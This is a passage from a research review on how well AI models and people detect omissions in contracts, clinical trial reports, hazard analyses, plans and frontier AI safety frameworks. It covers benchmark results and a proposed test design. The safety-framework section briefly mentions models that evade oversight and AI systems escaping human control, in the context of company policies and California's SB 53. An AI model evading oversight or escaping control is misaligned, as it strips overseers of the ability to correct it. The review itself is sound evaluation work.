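| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 24.8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ, a compressed version | 0.475 | 30.6% | 6% |

In these seven rows, the models that made fewer false absence claims quoted more clauses that weren't there. Gemma 3 4B had a false absence rate of zero because it quoted something almost every time, though the paper calls that rate impressive. Reasoning more than halved Qwen3 8B's false absence claims but more than doubled its wrong quotations, so it may have increased the model's readiness to quote more than its ability to tell whether a clause was present.

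Liu and colleagues suggest that false absence claims may reflect "laziness" or low confidence, but the rates of these claims can't establish the cause. The rates also leave out some misses. GPT-4.1 failed to quote about 31% of the clauses in full, and in most of those cases it quoted some text but not the whole marked passage.

A checklist creates more opportunities for false absence claims than an open question does, because the reviewer must give a verdict on every item instead of only the ones it thinks of. An average contract in this test contains about 12 of the 41 clause types on the list. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent and evenly spread, 59% of contracts would get at least one false absence claim (1 − 0.929¹²).

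The problem is worse for essential items, because most documents contain them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 contracts have an essential clause, and a model makes errors at GPT-4.1's average rates. It would mark the clause as missing from 67 of the contracts that have it and from 40 of the 50 that don't, so most of its absence claims would be wrong. Checking each absence claim a second time, as Fox and colleagues did for facts drawn from a transcript, could remove some of the wrong ones.

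Error rates vary by clause. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 on clauses that set which state's or country's law governs the contract, but close to zero on clauses about uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. The models tested are from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Missing clauses without a checklist

Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted omissions and other flaws in contracts from CUAD and a second dataset, then tested whether four models could tell that a contract had a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92.1% of the CUAD contracts from which they had removed something the law requires, but its precision was 48.8% and its accuracy 48.1%. Together, these figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real contracts have flaws of their own. The model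 scored about the same on ambiguous wording and contradictions, so omissions did not seem harder for it to detect than other flaws.

Models do much better when someone points to the gap. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that the term would have governed, and asked readers to predict what the parties had agreed. Models were right 88% of the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and members of the public about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, and about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

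The experiment suggests that a model can often work out what belongs in a gap once a checklist has exposed it. It doesn't show that a model would notice the missing term unprompted, because the description of the event indicates where to look, as the placeholders in AbsenceBench do.

### How experts choose the items for trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. The items are meant to be essential, unlike the clause types in CUAD. They include how the researchers chose the number of participants and who knew which treatment each patient was getting. SPIRIT is the matching list for protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts. Both lists changed in 2025, and CONSORT now has 30 items, while *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* gives 34.

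To update the list for *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected published criticisms of the 2010 version and evidence about which details affect a trial's reliability. They then put possible changes to a Delphi survey, in which a group rates each item over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Thirty experts discussed the results at a two-day meeting. They sometimes took a poll, but they didn't require a fixed share of votes to include an item.

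The list therefore depends on who takes part in the survey, whose participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and 17 patient representatives. The list also changes as opinions change. Two of the seven new items are how the researchers assessed harms and what conflicts of interest the authors had, and a report could satisfy the whole 2010 list without reporting either.

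### Opposite errors with the same list

Most studies of models using CONSORT have used the 2010 version, which has 37 items, counting the parts of each item separately. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, gave models a whole article and asked about one item at a time. On 50 trials that people had already annotated, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 97% and a recall of 77% for reported items. It rarely credited a paper with something the paper didn't report, but it marked 23% of the reported items "not met". Together with its 81% accuracy, these figures imply that about two in five of its "not met" verdicts were false absence claims.

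He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, found the opposite error. Models usually passed the items they should have failed. The researchers tested 16 models on 150 trials, for which trained methodologists had classified each item as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. The best F1 was 0.887 for compliant items but 0.385 for non-compliant ones, which included both missing and inadequate information.

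He and colleagues conclude that the models describe what is in a text instead of judging what should be there. Their prompt may also have contributed, because they asked the model to go through the whole list in one answer and write down only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item the model forgot counted as a pass. This is closer to listing than to judging, and Chen and colleagues found listing harder in their work on answer keys. The two studies also used different papers, different human standards and mostly different models, so a fair comparison would require running the same models on the same papers with both prompts.

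Accuracy also varies by item. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models on 41 trials of medical AI, using 11 items written for such trials. Average accuracy was above 80% on four items, including the one on the AI system's output, but 48.8% on whether the report gives the criteria for including or excluding input data.

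Scores can depend as much on which model does the checking as on which item it checks. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models score the same 20 trials against a 37-item checklist. ChatGPT-4o gave them an average of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. The gap between the highest and lowest averages equals almost 10 items. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, and disagreed most on whether it explained why the trial ended. No person scored the papers, so we don't know which model was most accurate.

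### When silence could mean two things

Some CONSORT items concern events that may never happen, such as changing the trial's methods partway through. If a paper mentions no changes, there may have been none, or the authors may have left them out.

The two larger studies treat this silence in opposite ways. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the model often marked such items "not met". The researchers considered this a mistake because the items didn't apply, and they dropped four of them from the final analysis. In the study by He and colleagues, models often answered "not applicable" because the paper mentioned no changes. The researchers considered this a mistake too, because they thought the paper should have said whether there were any. The same answer about the same paper could therefore be right in one study and wrong in the other.

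A clearer rule would make the scoring consistent, but it wouldn't show what happened in the trial. To find that out, a reviewer needs the plan written before the trial started, much as an auditor traces deliveries from the warehouse's records to the ledger.

### COMPare: checking papers against earlier plans

A trial's outcomes are the things it measures, such as blood pressure after six months. Researchers are supposed to name them publicly before the trial begins. Otherwise they could measure 20 things and report only the three that make the drug look good, and readers would have no way to know about the other 17.

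Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, from the trial's entry in a public registry. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome, and for outcomes that weren't in the plan. They counted a change as correctly reported if the paper declared it. Two researchers and a senior academic checked each trial, which took one to seven hours.

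The papers omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes, which are the main ones in each trial, and 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Planned secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
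|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

*JAMA* and the *New England Journal* replied that they didn't have space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed. The *New England Journal* also pointed out that any reader could compare the documents, though this takes a few hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date and said they relied on protocols instead. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial.

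The editors' point about the records had some merit, though. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

People also wrongly report things as missing. Goldacre and colleagues learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded, and in both cases the "missing" outcome was in the paper in different words. The true number may be higher, since these are only the errors that somebody pointed out. The *New England Journal* made the opposite mistake when it insisted that a paper had reported a planned outcome for "week 4". The plan meant four weeks after treatment ended, but the paper's figure was for the fourth week of treatment.

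Models can now do a similar comparison cheaply. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 150 trials. Their system found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared and 422 of the 431 that researchers had added. It correctly matched 821 of the 829 outcomes that appeared in both versions. Checking each trial cost between 13 cents and $1.80. This task is easier than COMPare's, because registry entries list outcomes in separate fields, whereas a journal article may mention an outcome anywhere.

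### Whether endorsement improves reporting

Hundreds of journals endorse the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 items. The review can't show that endorsement was the cause, since journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse the checklist.

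Reporting has also improved over time. Srinivasan and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 21,041 trial reports and found that the average share of items reported rose from 27.3% for 1966–1990 to 57.0% for 2010–2024. Both figures may be too low because the model tends to mark items as missing when they are present, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. CONSORT, which first appeared in 1996, may have contributed, as may the many other changes in medical publishing over those decades.

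COMPare shows that a journal's endorsement of reporting rules may not ensure compliance when nobody checks. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, yet each published trials that broke its rules on outcomes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) write in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* that checking papers before peer review makes reporting more complete, but few journals have the resources to do it by hand.

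### When a mention isn't enough

A document can mention an item without dealing with it properly. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examined contract clauses written by AI models and gives the example "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties." This clause would pass a check that only looks for a dispute clause, but it names no procedure or court. The study also found termination clauses with no cure period, which is the time a company gets to fix a breach before the other side can end the contract.

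Models make this mistake with trials as well. He and colleagues found that models often accepted a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients. Even if the list is perfectly random, a doctor who can see that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back a very sick patient until the following slot.

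Even a fully reported item may describe a weakness. A paper that states that patients and doctors all knew who was getting the drug has met the item on blinding, but their knowledge could have biased the results. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT isn't meant for assessing a trial's quality.

One remedy for passing mentions is to split each item into its parts. For example, one SPIRIT item covers both care after the trial and compensation for patients it harms, and a protocol might address only one of them. Jiang and colleagues turned 83 items from the two lists into 119 narrower questions, which annotators answered for 100 protocols and the 100 papers reporting those trials. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.893 when given the passages experts had marked as relevant, and 0.822 when a smaller, specially trained model chose the passages. In a small test with ten questions and five pairs of documents,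 giving the model the full text instead reduced F1 to 0.476. Narrower questions make it clearer what counts as an adequate answer, but they also give a model more chances to miss the right passage and wrongly report that something is missing.

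## Plans with missing parts: fault trees and AI safety frameworks

Clinical trial protocols have an agreed list of contents, SPIRIT, but most plans have no such list and no source text to compare them with, so the reviewer has to work out what the plan needs. In a well-known experiment, people made far too little allowance for what a diagram left out, even though the instructions warned them that it was probably incomplete. Engineers have methods for turning a plan's steps into questions about what might be missing. There is little evidence on whether AI models can find an unmarked gap in a plan, and apparently none on how well they review the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

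### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree, as described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems".

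One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category they could see. The instructions said that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make the faults on it rarer, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under "all other problems". For students who saw the tree without those three branches, the last category should therefore have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

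| Who saw which tree | People | "All other problems" | What it should have been | Share of the missing probability that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

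The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students, which seems a little harsh because, on the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability and the students moved 16%. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of it, and both groups of mechanics were small.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list of risks may therefore make a whole project look safer.

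### Why people overlook missing branches

One possible explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come to mind easily. People who read "ignition system" think of spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings nothing in particular to mind. The categories may also be ambiguous, so that someone who thinks of a loose starter cable files it under "battery" when the tree has no branch for the starting system. Or people may find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included every common cause.

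Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability explained much of the error, ambiguity added to it, and credibility explained none of it.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. People who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They found the task hard and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. This happened mainly among people who knew less about the subject. An inexperienced reviewer asked for a long list of gaps might therefore take running out of ideas as evidence that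 the plan is complete.

Psychologists have found a related asymmetry called the feature-positive effect. People and animals learn more easily when the presence of a feature signals something than when its absence does.

The fault-tree experiment measured people's estimates but did not test whether they could name the missing branches. A mechanic who gave "all other problems" too small a share might still have listed the ignition system immediately if asked what else could go wrong.

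### Guide words

Hazard analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm, includes a way to look for hazards without starting from a list of them. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical plants and similar industries have used since the 1970s. A team goes through a system part by part and combines each parameter, such as temperature or flow, with a short set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "no" and "flow" make "no flow", and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what protection exists.

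The method also applies to plans. Suppose a plan to move a customer database includes this step: "At 6:00 p.m. on Sunday, switch all programs from the old database to the new one."

| Guide word | What might happen | Question for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | No program can connect to the new database | How does the company return to the old one? |
| Less | Only some programs switch | How will staff find the ones still using the old database? |
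| More | A test program switches too and starts changing real records | What keeps test programs away from customers' data? |
| Late | The switch is still unfinished when the office opens on Monday | Who can cancel it, and by what time? |
| Reverse | The company switches back after a day of trading | What happens to Monday's orders? |

The first row leads to the missing rollback step, and the fourth to the missing authority to cancel, without anyone having to list either beforehand. The guide words turn an open question into a series of narrow ones that a reviewer can answer by searching the plan.

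However, the team still has to imagine each deviation and judge whether it matters. *HAZOP–UML* notes that success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and how the team works together. The number of questions also grows quickly. A plan with 20 steps, three parameters per step and five guide words produces 300 combinations, most of which will reveal no problem.

Guide words also depend on the steps a plan already has, so they find a missing safeguard more easily than a missing task. None of the questions about the switch would prompt the team to ask whether the company must eventually delete the old copy of its customers' data. The set of guide words may itself be incomplete. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) states that most of them should work for systems that use machine learning, but that they might miss some deviations.

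### Models as hazard analysts

Several studies have asked language models to do this kind of analysis. Some used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for examining what happens if a controller fails to give a command, gives a wrong one, or gives one too early or too late. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tried it with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. The paper concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention because of reliability problems. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's analyses, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

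These are case studies of one or two systems. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 hazard analyses from engineering projects at car companies. Every analysis involves the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic differ. Nine models described what could happen and who was at risk, then rated the danger using the car industry's safety standard. An LLM judge compared the descriptions with those of certified engineers.

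The models almost always identified the right people at risk, but no model scored above 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1 for describing a chain of events that fits the particular situation. Wu and colleagues say the models generally describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with these low scores.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the errors, they found that models often left out details such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead, without giving the distance. The distance matters because it affects whether the driver has time to react. The missing slope is a less convincing example because the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention one. Wu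 and colleagues don't report how often models made such omissions.

Judging how much a hazard mattered was harder. The best model scored 0.261 on the overall risk class, using an average of F1 scores that weights rare and common classes equally. A simple set of rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning, models put 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the class that needs none, up from 14.9%. A reviewer with this weakness could notice a missing safeguard and then dismiss it as unimportant.

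### Missing steps and preconditions

Models also leave things out of the plans they write. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), models planned routes and tasks in a simulated grid world. They mostly understood the missions, but no model wrote a plan that worked by itself when a mission had ten or more subgoals. The long plans typically left out the steps for opening doors and clearing obstacles.

An action's preconditions are what must be true before it can work, such as a door being open before someone walks through it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that, on problems needing 2 to 30 actions, four models ignored preconditions and failed to reach the goal in most cases. The models were told that some problems might be impossible, but they rarely identified the ones that were. The paper recommends adding a program that blocks any action whose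 preconditions aren't met.

Everyday instructions also have preconditions, but nobody has written them in a form that a program can check. *How2Everything* (2026) describes a sale in which the co-owners have the right to buy first. One model's plan left out the 30 days the seller must wait for the co-owners' answer, while the plans from Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 included it.

Writing a complete plan is a different task from noticing what someone else's plan lacks, and *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the second. It turns each of 6,885 sets of instructions from the how-to website wikiHow into several tasks. In one, the model sees instructions with a step removed and the gap marked, and chooses the missing step from four candidates. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 78.2% of the time, while several small models did no better than guessing.

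As with the placeholders in AbsenceBench, the model doesn't have to notice the gap. In another task, the researchers replace a step with one from a different procedure and don't say where. The best model found the replacement 71.1% of the time. The original step is missing here too, but the model can look for a step that doesn't belong. To test whether models notice a missing step, Rahmani and colleagues could have removed one, renumbered the rest, and asked whether the instructions were complete.

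The evaluation of plans that models wrote from scratch did count omissions. An LLM judge compared each plan with the wikiHow version and looked for failures serious enough to prevent success. One plan for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour had the cook sift the flour several times but never add cornstarch. Every instruction is easy to follow, but the result is still all-purpose flour. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided critical failures in 92.1% of its plans and chose the right missing step 73.6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a plan can succeed in many ways while the multiple-choice task accepts one answer. Still, models that were better at spotting the replaced step generally wrote better plans, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash were the top two at both writing plans and choosing the missing step.

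One experiment did test whether a model could find an unmarked gap. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a planning problem in which a robot heats soup, but no available action turns on the microwave. The prompt, which didn't mention microwaves, told the model to examine every object and action, check whether the preconditions could be met, and identify anything missing. The model named the missing action and explained that the robot couldn't wait for the microwave to finish if nothing had started it.

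The result is encouraging, but it comes from one problem, with no complete version to test whether the model would have reported a gap anyway. The problem also contained a clue, because one action required the microwave to be on and no other action could turn it on, much as a contract may refer to a schedule that isn't attached. A migration plan with no rollback step contains no such clue, and there is very little evidence that models can find that kind of gap in a plan.

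### What AI safety frameworks leave out

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and that many of the measures are voluntary. Frameworks cover dangers that may not have appeared yet, so past failures offer limited help in deciding what to include.

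*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks with an outside checklist of 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored every framework on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. Two more researchers then reviewed the scores.

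Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. G42 came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

A score of 18% doesn't mean that 82% of the essentials were missing. A framework could lose points by mentioning something too briefly, or by saying that the company "may" do it instead of "will". But some elements were absent or nearly absent everywhere:

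- No company committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All 12 scored 0%.
- No company had a real process for discovering unknown kinds of risk. All scored 10% or less.
- No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- Eleven of the 12 had no formal management committee for risk, and seven scored 0% on internal audit.
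- Measures against losing control of a model had a median score of 6%.

Like CONSORT, the criteria don't measure quality. A company could get a high score for defining a danger threshold that it has set far too high. It could also do more or less in practice than its framework promises. The scores apply only to the versions in the study. Anthropic, for example, replaced its version in February 2026.

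The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues rated Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of safety practices, while the SaferAI study covered only the commitments in the frameworks.

### The contents California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides another list. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the relevant section, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

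1. Using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. Reducing the risks that those assessments find
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
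6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes
10. Managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that evade oversight

The law's list is much less detailed than the study's, and some of the most commonly absent elements aren't on it.

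| Element | Does SB 53 list it? | Scores in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Eight of 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds |
| Assessment by third parties | Yes | None scored above 25% on outside input into its evaluation methods |
| Internal governance | Yes, but without naming an audit or a risk officer | Seven of 12 scored 0% on internal audit |
| A maximum acceptable risk | No | All scored below 25% |
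| A search for unknown kinds of risk | No | All scored 10% or less |
| Independent reports by outside evaluators | No | All scored 0% |

A framework could therefore cover all ten subjects and still lack half the elements in this table. The law also requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, which leaves room for a vague answer. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer specific ones.

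The law handles deliberate gaps better than oversights, because readers can at least see that something is missing. A company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

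### Do the criteria suit AI?

Criteria from aviation and nuclear power may be unfair to AI companies. Those industries developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and they have data to estimate how often things fail. Nobody has comparable data on an AI system escaping human control. Cohere makes a similar argument in its framework, where it excludes some risks on the grounds that research on their likelihood is still immature. Stelling and colleagues accept part of the objection, calling their criteria an aspirational benchmark and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

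They reply that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries, so it is useful to know how far those companies fall short. They also argue that AI may need more advance planning than those industries did, because some of its possible harms are irreversible and leave no chance to learn from the first accident.

Their strongest evidence is the "peer ceiling," which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. A score at least that high seems possible with practices that AI companies have already put in writing, though no company has shown that it can adopt them all at once.

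The reply works better for some criteria than others. In governance, the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies could probably do much better by copying their peers. A risk committee works much the same way at an AI company as at a nuclear company. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, and the objection has more force, because a company can't state a meaningful probability of disaster if nobody knows how to estimate it.

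Comparing a company with its peers also can't reveal what every company has left out. No company promised not to suppress outside evaluators' findings, so that promise adds nothing to the peer ceiling. Only a list from another source could expose this gap. Immature science is a poor excuse for the omission, because the promise requires no new research.

### No test of models as framework reviewers

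People did the scoring in this study, and nobody appears to have published a test of a language model reviewing such frameworks. The nearest example is Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which presents Claude Opus 4.1's unedited scoring of the SB 53 bill. The model reviewed a proposed law instead of a company's plan, and it scored the bill against a set of AI principles that someone had given it.

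Stelling and colleagues have published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A researcher could give a model the same 12 frameworks without the criteria and see which of the gaps it reports. However, the study's results may be in the training data of any model trained since it came out.

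## How to build a test with an outside checklist

To test whether a reviewer notices what plans lack, an evaluator needs plans with known omissions and a list of essentials drawn from other sources. The design below is a proposal because no published study appears to combine all its steps, but most of the steps have some evidence behind them. The running example is a company that wants a model to review its plans for moving customer databases to new systems.

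### Choosing the reader and the threshold

The evaluator starts by naming the person who will rely on the plan and the decision that person has to make. For example, a manager may have to decide on Friday whether a move can go ahead that weekend. An item is essential if its absence would be material to the decision under the test from securities law.

Some essentials matter more than others, so the evaluator also writes down three grades:

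- Critical: without the item, she would call off the move.
- Serious: she would let the move go ahead only once someone had added the item.
- Lesser: she would want the item added but wouldn't delay the move for it.

The manager should grade some of the items herself. Written definitions make the grades more consistent, as they did in OmissionBench.

### Writing the list

Two engineers who haven't seen the test plans each write a list of what a plan must include, working alone. If they read the plans first, they might think only of what those plans contain. The engineers should draw on technical standards, reports of past failures and their own experience, because each source has gaps.

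Records of past failures depend on who was looking for them. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI agents that review code, using real vulnerabilities from one organisation. Some were found by outsiders paid to report bugs, some by hired testers and some by the organisation's own engineers, and each group tends to find certain kinds of vulnerability more than others. Lists written by experts also need checking. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams analyse how treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong, then compared the teams' findings with the hospital's incident reports and showed the findings to other health professionals. An evaluator could check a draft list in the same two ways.

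Once both engineers have finished, a model can suggest additions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) used a model to build the rubrics for GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, such as how to prepare the dish in the picture. The model researches each question on the web and drafts a list of what a full answer should contain. It checks its sources, researches the question again from scratch, and merges the results. People then revise the list.

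A second round of this refinement changed little. That could mean the lists were nearly complete, or that the same model could not find what was still missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that combining several lists from one model still left many gaps, which is a reason to have people write the first lists.

GAMUT's rubrics also distinguish lists that require every item from lists that require only some. For example, a migration plan might have to warn customers in at least one of three ways: by email, by text message or on the website. A checklist that required all three would produce false alarms.

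Other items are essential only under certain conditions, which the checklist should state. For reviews of research papers, *ActReview* (2026) counts a missing efficiency analysis as a weakness only if the reviewed paper claims its work is efficient, fast or suitable for large-scale use. Similarly, a plan needs a step for converting old records only if the new system stores them differently.

Finally, the evaluator checks the list against a few plans that experienced people consider good. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* used a similar check on model-written tests for computer programs, which rejected most correct programs. After the researchers discarded every set of tests that rejected one program known to be correct, the remaining sets rejected at most 5% of correct programs, though somewhat more when the programs came from other model families. When a good plan lacks an item on the list, a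 person should review the case before removing the item, because a migration that went well may have lacked a rollback step and never needed one.

### Removing items and checking that they are gone

The evaluator needs complete plans to start from. She can make them by adding any missing checklist items to real plans. She then copies the complete plans and removes one essential item from each copy.

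Deleting the rollback step may leave traces of it elsewhere in the plan. The timetable might reserve an hour for "going back to the old system", and the contact list might name the person who decides whether to go back. Someone who knows what the evaluator removed should search the copy for these traces. A second person, who doesn't know, should check that the copy still reads naturally and that nothing else disappeared. If 44% of attempts fail, as in OmissionBench, making 60 usable copies would take about 107 attempts.

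### Complete twins and decoys

The reviewer also reads the complete version of each document, so the test can measure how often it reports omissions that don't exist. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* shows why this is necessary, even for an easy task. GPT-5.1 checked answer keys that each listed which of 15 words fit a simple rule, and it could see all 15 words. It named 63.6% of the words that researchers had removed from the keys, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the keys that were already complete.

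Some of the complete plans should be decoys that leave out an item many plans need but these plans don't. For example, a plan might move an archive that nobody edits, with staff using the old copy until they have checked the new one for a month. It has no rollback step because there is nothing to roll back. A reviewer that flags the missing step is probably comparing every plan with a standard list without considering what the plan is for.

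*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) includes decoys in a test of whether judges notice outdated citations. The citations are to RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. In the faulty answers, a newer RFC had replaced the one cited, while in the decoys a newer RFC had only updated the cited one, so the citation was still good. When four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, they caught 31 to 46 of the 48 faults and wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys.

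Another control asked about a date before the replacement existed, which made the same citations correct. In a pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges, but it also flagged 43 of 48 in this control. Its catch rate alone would have made it look like a good judge.

The study also shows why scorers should read the reason for each flag. Three of the judges each flagged 19 to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the newer RFC, but none of these flags was about whether the RFC was current. Counting every flag as a false alarm would have made the judges look much worse at the task than they were.

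### Asking twice

The reviewer reads every plan in two separate runs. In the first, the open run, it gets a description of the manager and her decision and has to say whether the plan lacks anything she needs. The prompt does not name any possible omissions.

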